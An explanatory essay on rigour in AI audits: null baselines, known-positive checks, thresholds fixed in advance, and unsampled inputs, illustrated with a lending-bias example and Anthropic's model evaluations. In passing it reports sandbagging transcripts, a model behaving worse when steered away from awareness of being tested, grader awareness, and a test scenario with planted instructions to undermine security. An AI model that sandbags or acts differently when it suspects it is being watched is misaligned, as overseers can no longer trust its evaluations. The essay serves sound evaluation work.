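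A sample with no transcripts above the sandbagging cutoff also isn't strong evidence of improvement. In June, Anthropic had graded 2,440 transcripts from the earlier model, and nine scored high enough for sandbagging or other concerning behaviour to need human review. Even if all nine had been above the cutoff for sandbagging, a new sample of 800 with the same underlying rate would have about a 5% chance of containing no such transcripts.

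### Controls in both directions

A null baseline shows what results a method produces when there is nothing to find. Anthropic used five unrelated steering directions as a baseline, including one derived from the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Steering away from one of the test-awareness directions made the model misbehave more and mention being tested less often, but some of the unrelated directions increased misbehaviour by a similar amount. Without this baseline, readers might have attributed the whole increase to the model's reduced awareness of testing. The unrelated directions didn't consistently change how often the model mentioned being tested, so that effect is more specific to the test-awareness direction.

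Testing a method on a known-positive case shows whether it can detect an effect that is present, which matters most when researchers report finding nothing. Anthropic looked for awareness of graders with sparse autoencoders and couldn't measure it. Two other tools did find signs of it, so the company suspects that its autoencoders lacked the right features or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate. If the autoencoders had been the only tool, a reader could have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't aware of graders.

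In the lending case, the lender could train a copy of the model to penalise one nationality for 2% of applicants, and check that the test finds those applicants. This requires training an extra model, and a planted rule may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

Passing such a check doesn't prove that a measure is accurate. Anthropic compared three measures of test awareness. All three distinguished test transcripts from real use and gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, but the correlations between them were small. Each may capture a different aspect of awareness, or some may be noisy, and the checks can't show which.

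### Thresholds before results

The share of applicants whose effect exceeds a threshold depends on where the threshold is set. In the lending case, the effect exceeds 0.01 logits for 100% of applicants, 1 logit for 2% and 3.5 logits for none. A lender who has already seen the results could set the threshold at 3.5 logits and report no violations.

The supervisor should therefore fix the threshold, the sample size and the consequence before the test. For example, it could require evidence that nationality changes the logit by more than 0.5 for fewer than one applicant in 1,000. By the rule of three, the lender would need to test about 3,000 random applications and find no change that large to show this with 95% confidence. If the supervisor allowed one such change, the lender would need about 4,700 applications for the same confidence.

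A threshold fixed in advance can still depend on a poor test. In a September test of how well it could run an online influence campaign, a version of Anthropic's model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because scores seemed to have reached the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the test, but they would be more convincing alongside a rule written beforehand for what to do when scores reach the ceiling. Still, the threshold at least lets readers see where the company had to use its judgement.

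### Can anyone read all this?

According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable (2026)*, engineers want interpretability research to explain a model's errors, while policymakers and auditors want it to provide "system-level summaries". A supervisor with hundreds of models to review can't study a histogram for every feature of each one.

A better summary can still be short. The lending result fits in one sentence: "For about 2% of applicants, nationality multiplies the odds of refusal by 20, and for the rest it hardly matters." Most people would find this easier to understand than a mean of 0.08 logits. The interval, the plot and the controls can go on later pages for specialists. The insurance supervisors likewise recommend more technical detail for auditors than for policyholders.

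*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World (2026)* proposes attaching a card to each explanation that states which interpretations are valid. In one of its two examples, the card accompanies counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for an applicant to get a loan, and is easy to write for ordinary readers. The other card, for SHAP values in a medical diagnosis, is more technical, and it is less clear what it should contain. User studies have not yet measured how much the cards help.

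This suggests choosing a measure partly by how easy it is to explain. If describing a score correctly takes a page of qualifications, an official who has to act on it may be better off with a simpler measurement, such as the change in the output when one fact in the application changes.

### Inputs nobody sampled

Every interval and bound in this section applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If the lender's 1,000 applications came from one region, they would provide little evidence about applicants elsewhere, however carefully the lender analysed them.

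Anthropic describes a difficult version of this problem. Its model showed more awareness of being tested in scenarios that looked suspicious, such as one in which a previous copy of the model had left instructions for undermining security. If the model would be just as suspicious in a real case, the tests would still be representative, but if not, they could be too reassuring. Anthropic can't tell which because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.

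Worst-case guarantees for circuits cover untested inputs, but only within a defined region. For other inputs, a supervisor can limit approval to the kinds of cases in the sample, require the developer to monitor new cases, and repeat the test when the mix of cases changes.

It can also limit the damage from a wrong answer. The insurance supervisors recommend that a system fail safely or hand the case to a person when nobody can be confident how it will behave in new conditions. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI only for certain risks, or setting a minimum for the result. Such a minimum protects against underestimates on untested inputs because it doesn't depend on knowing how the model handles them.
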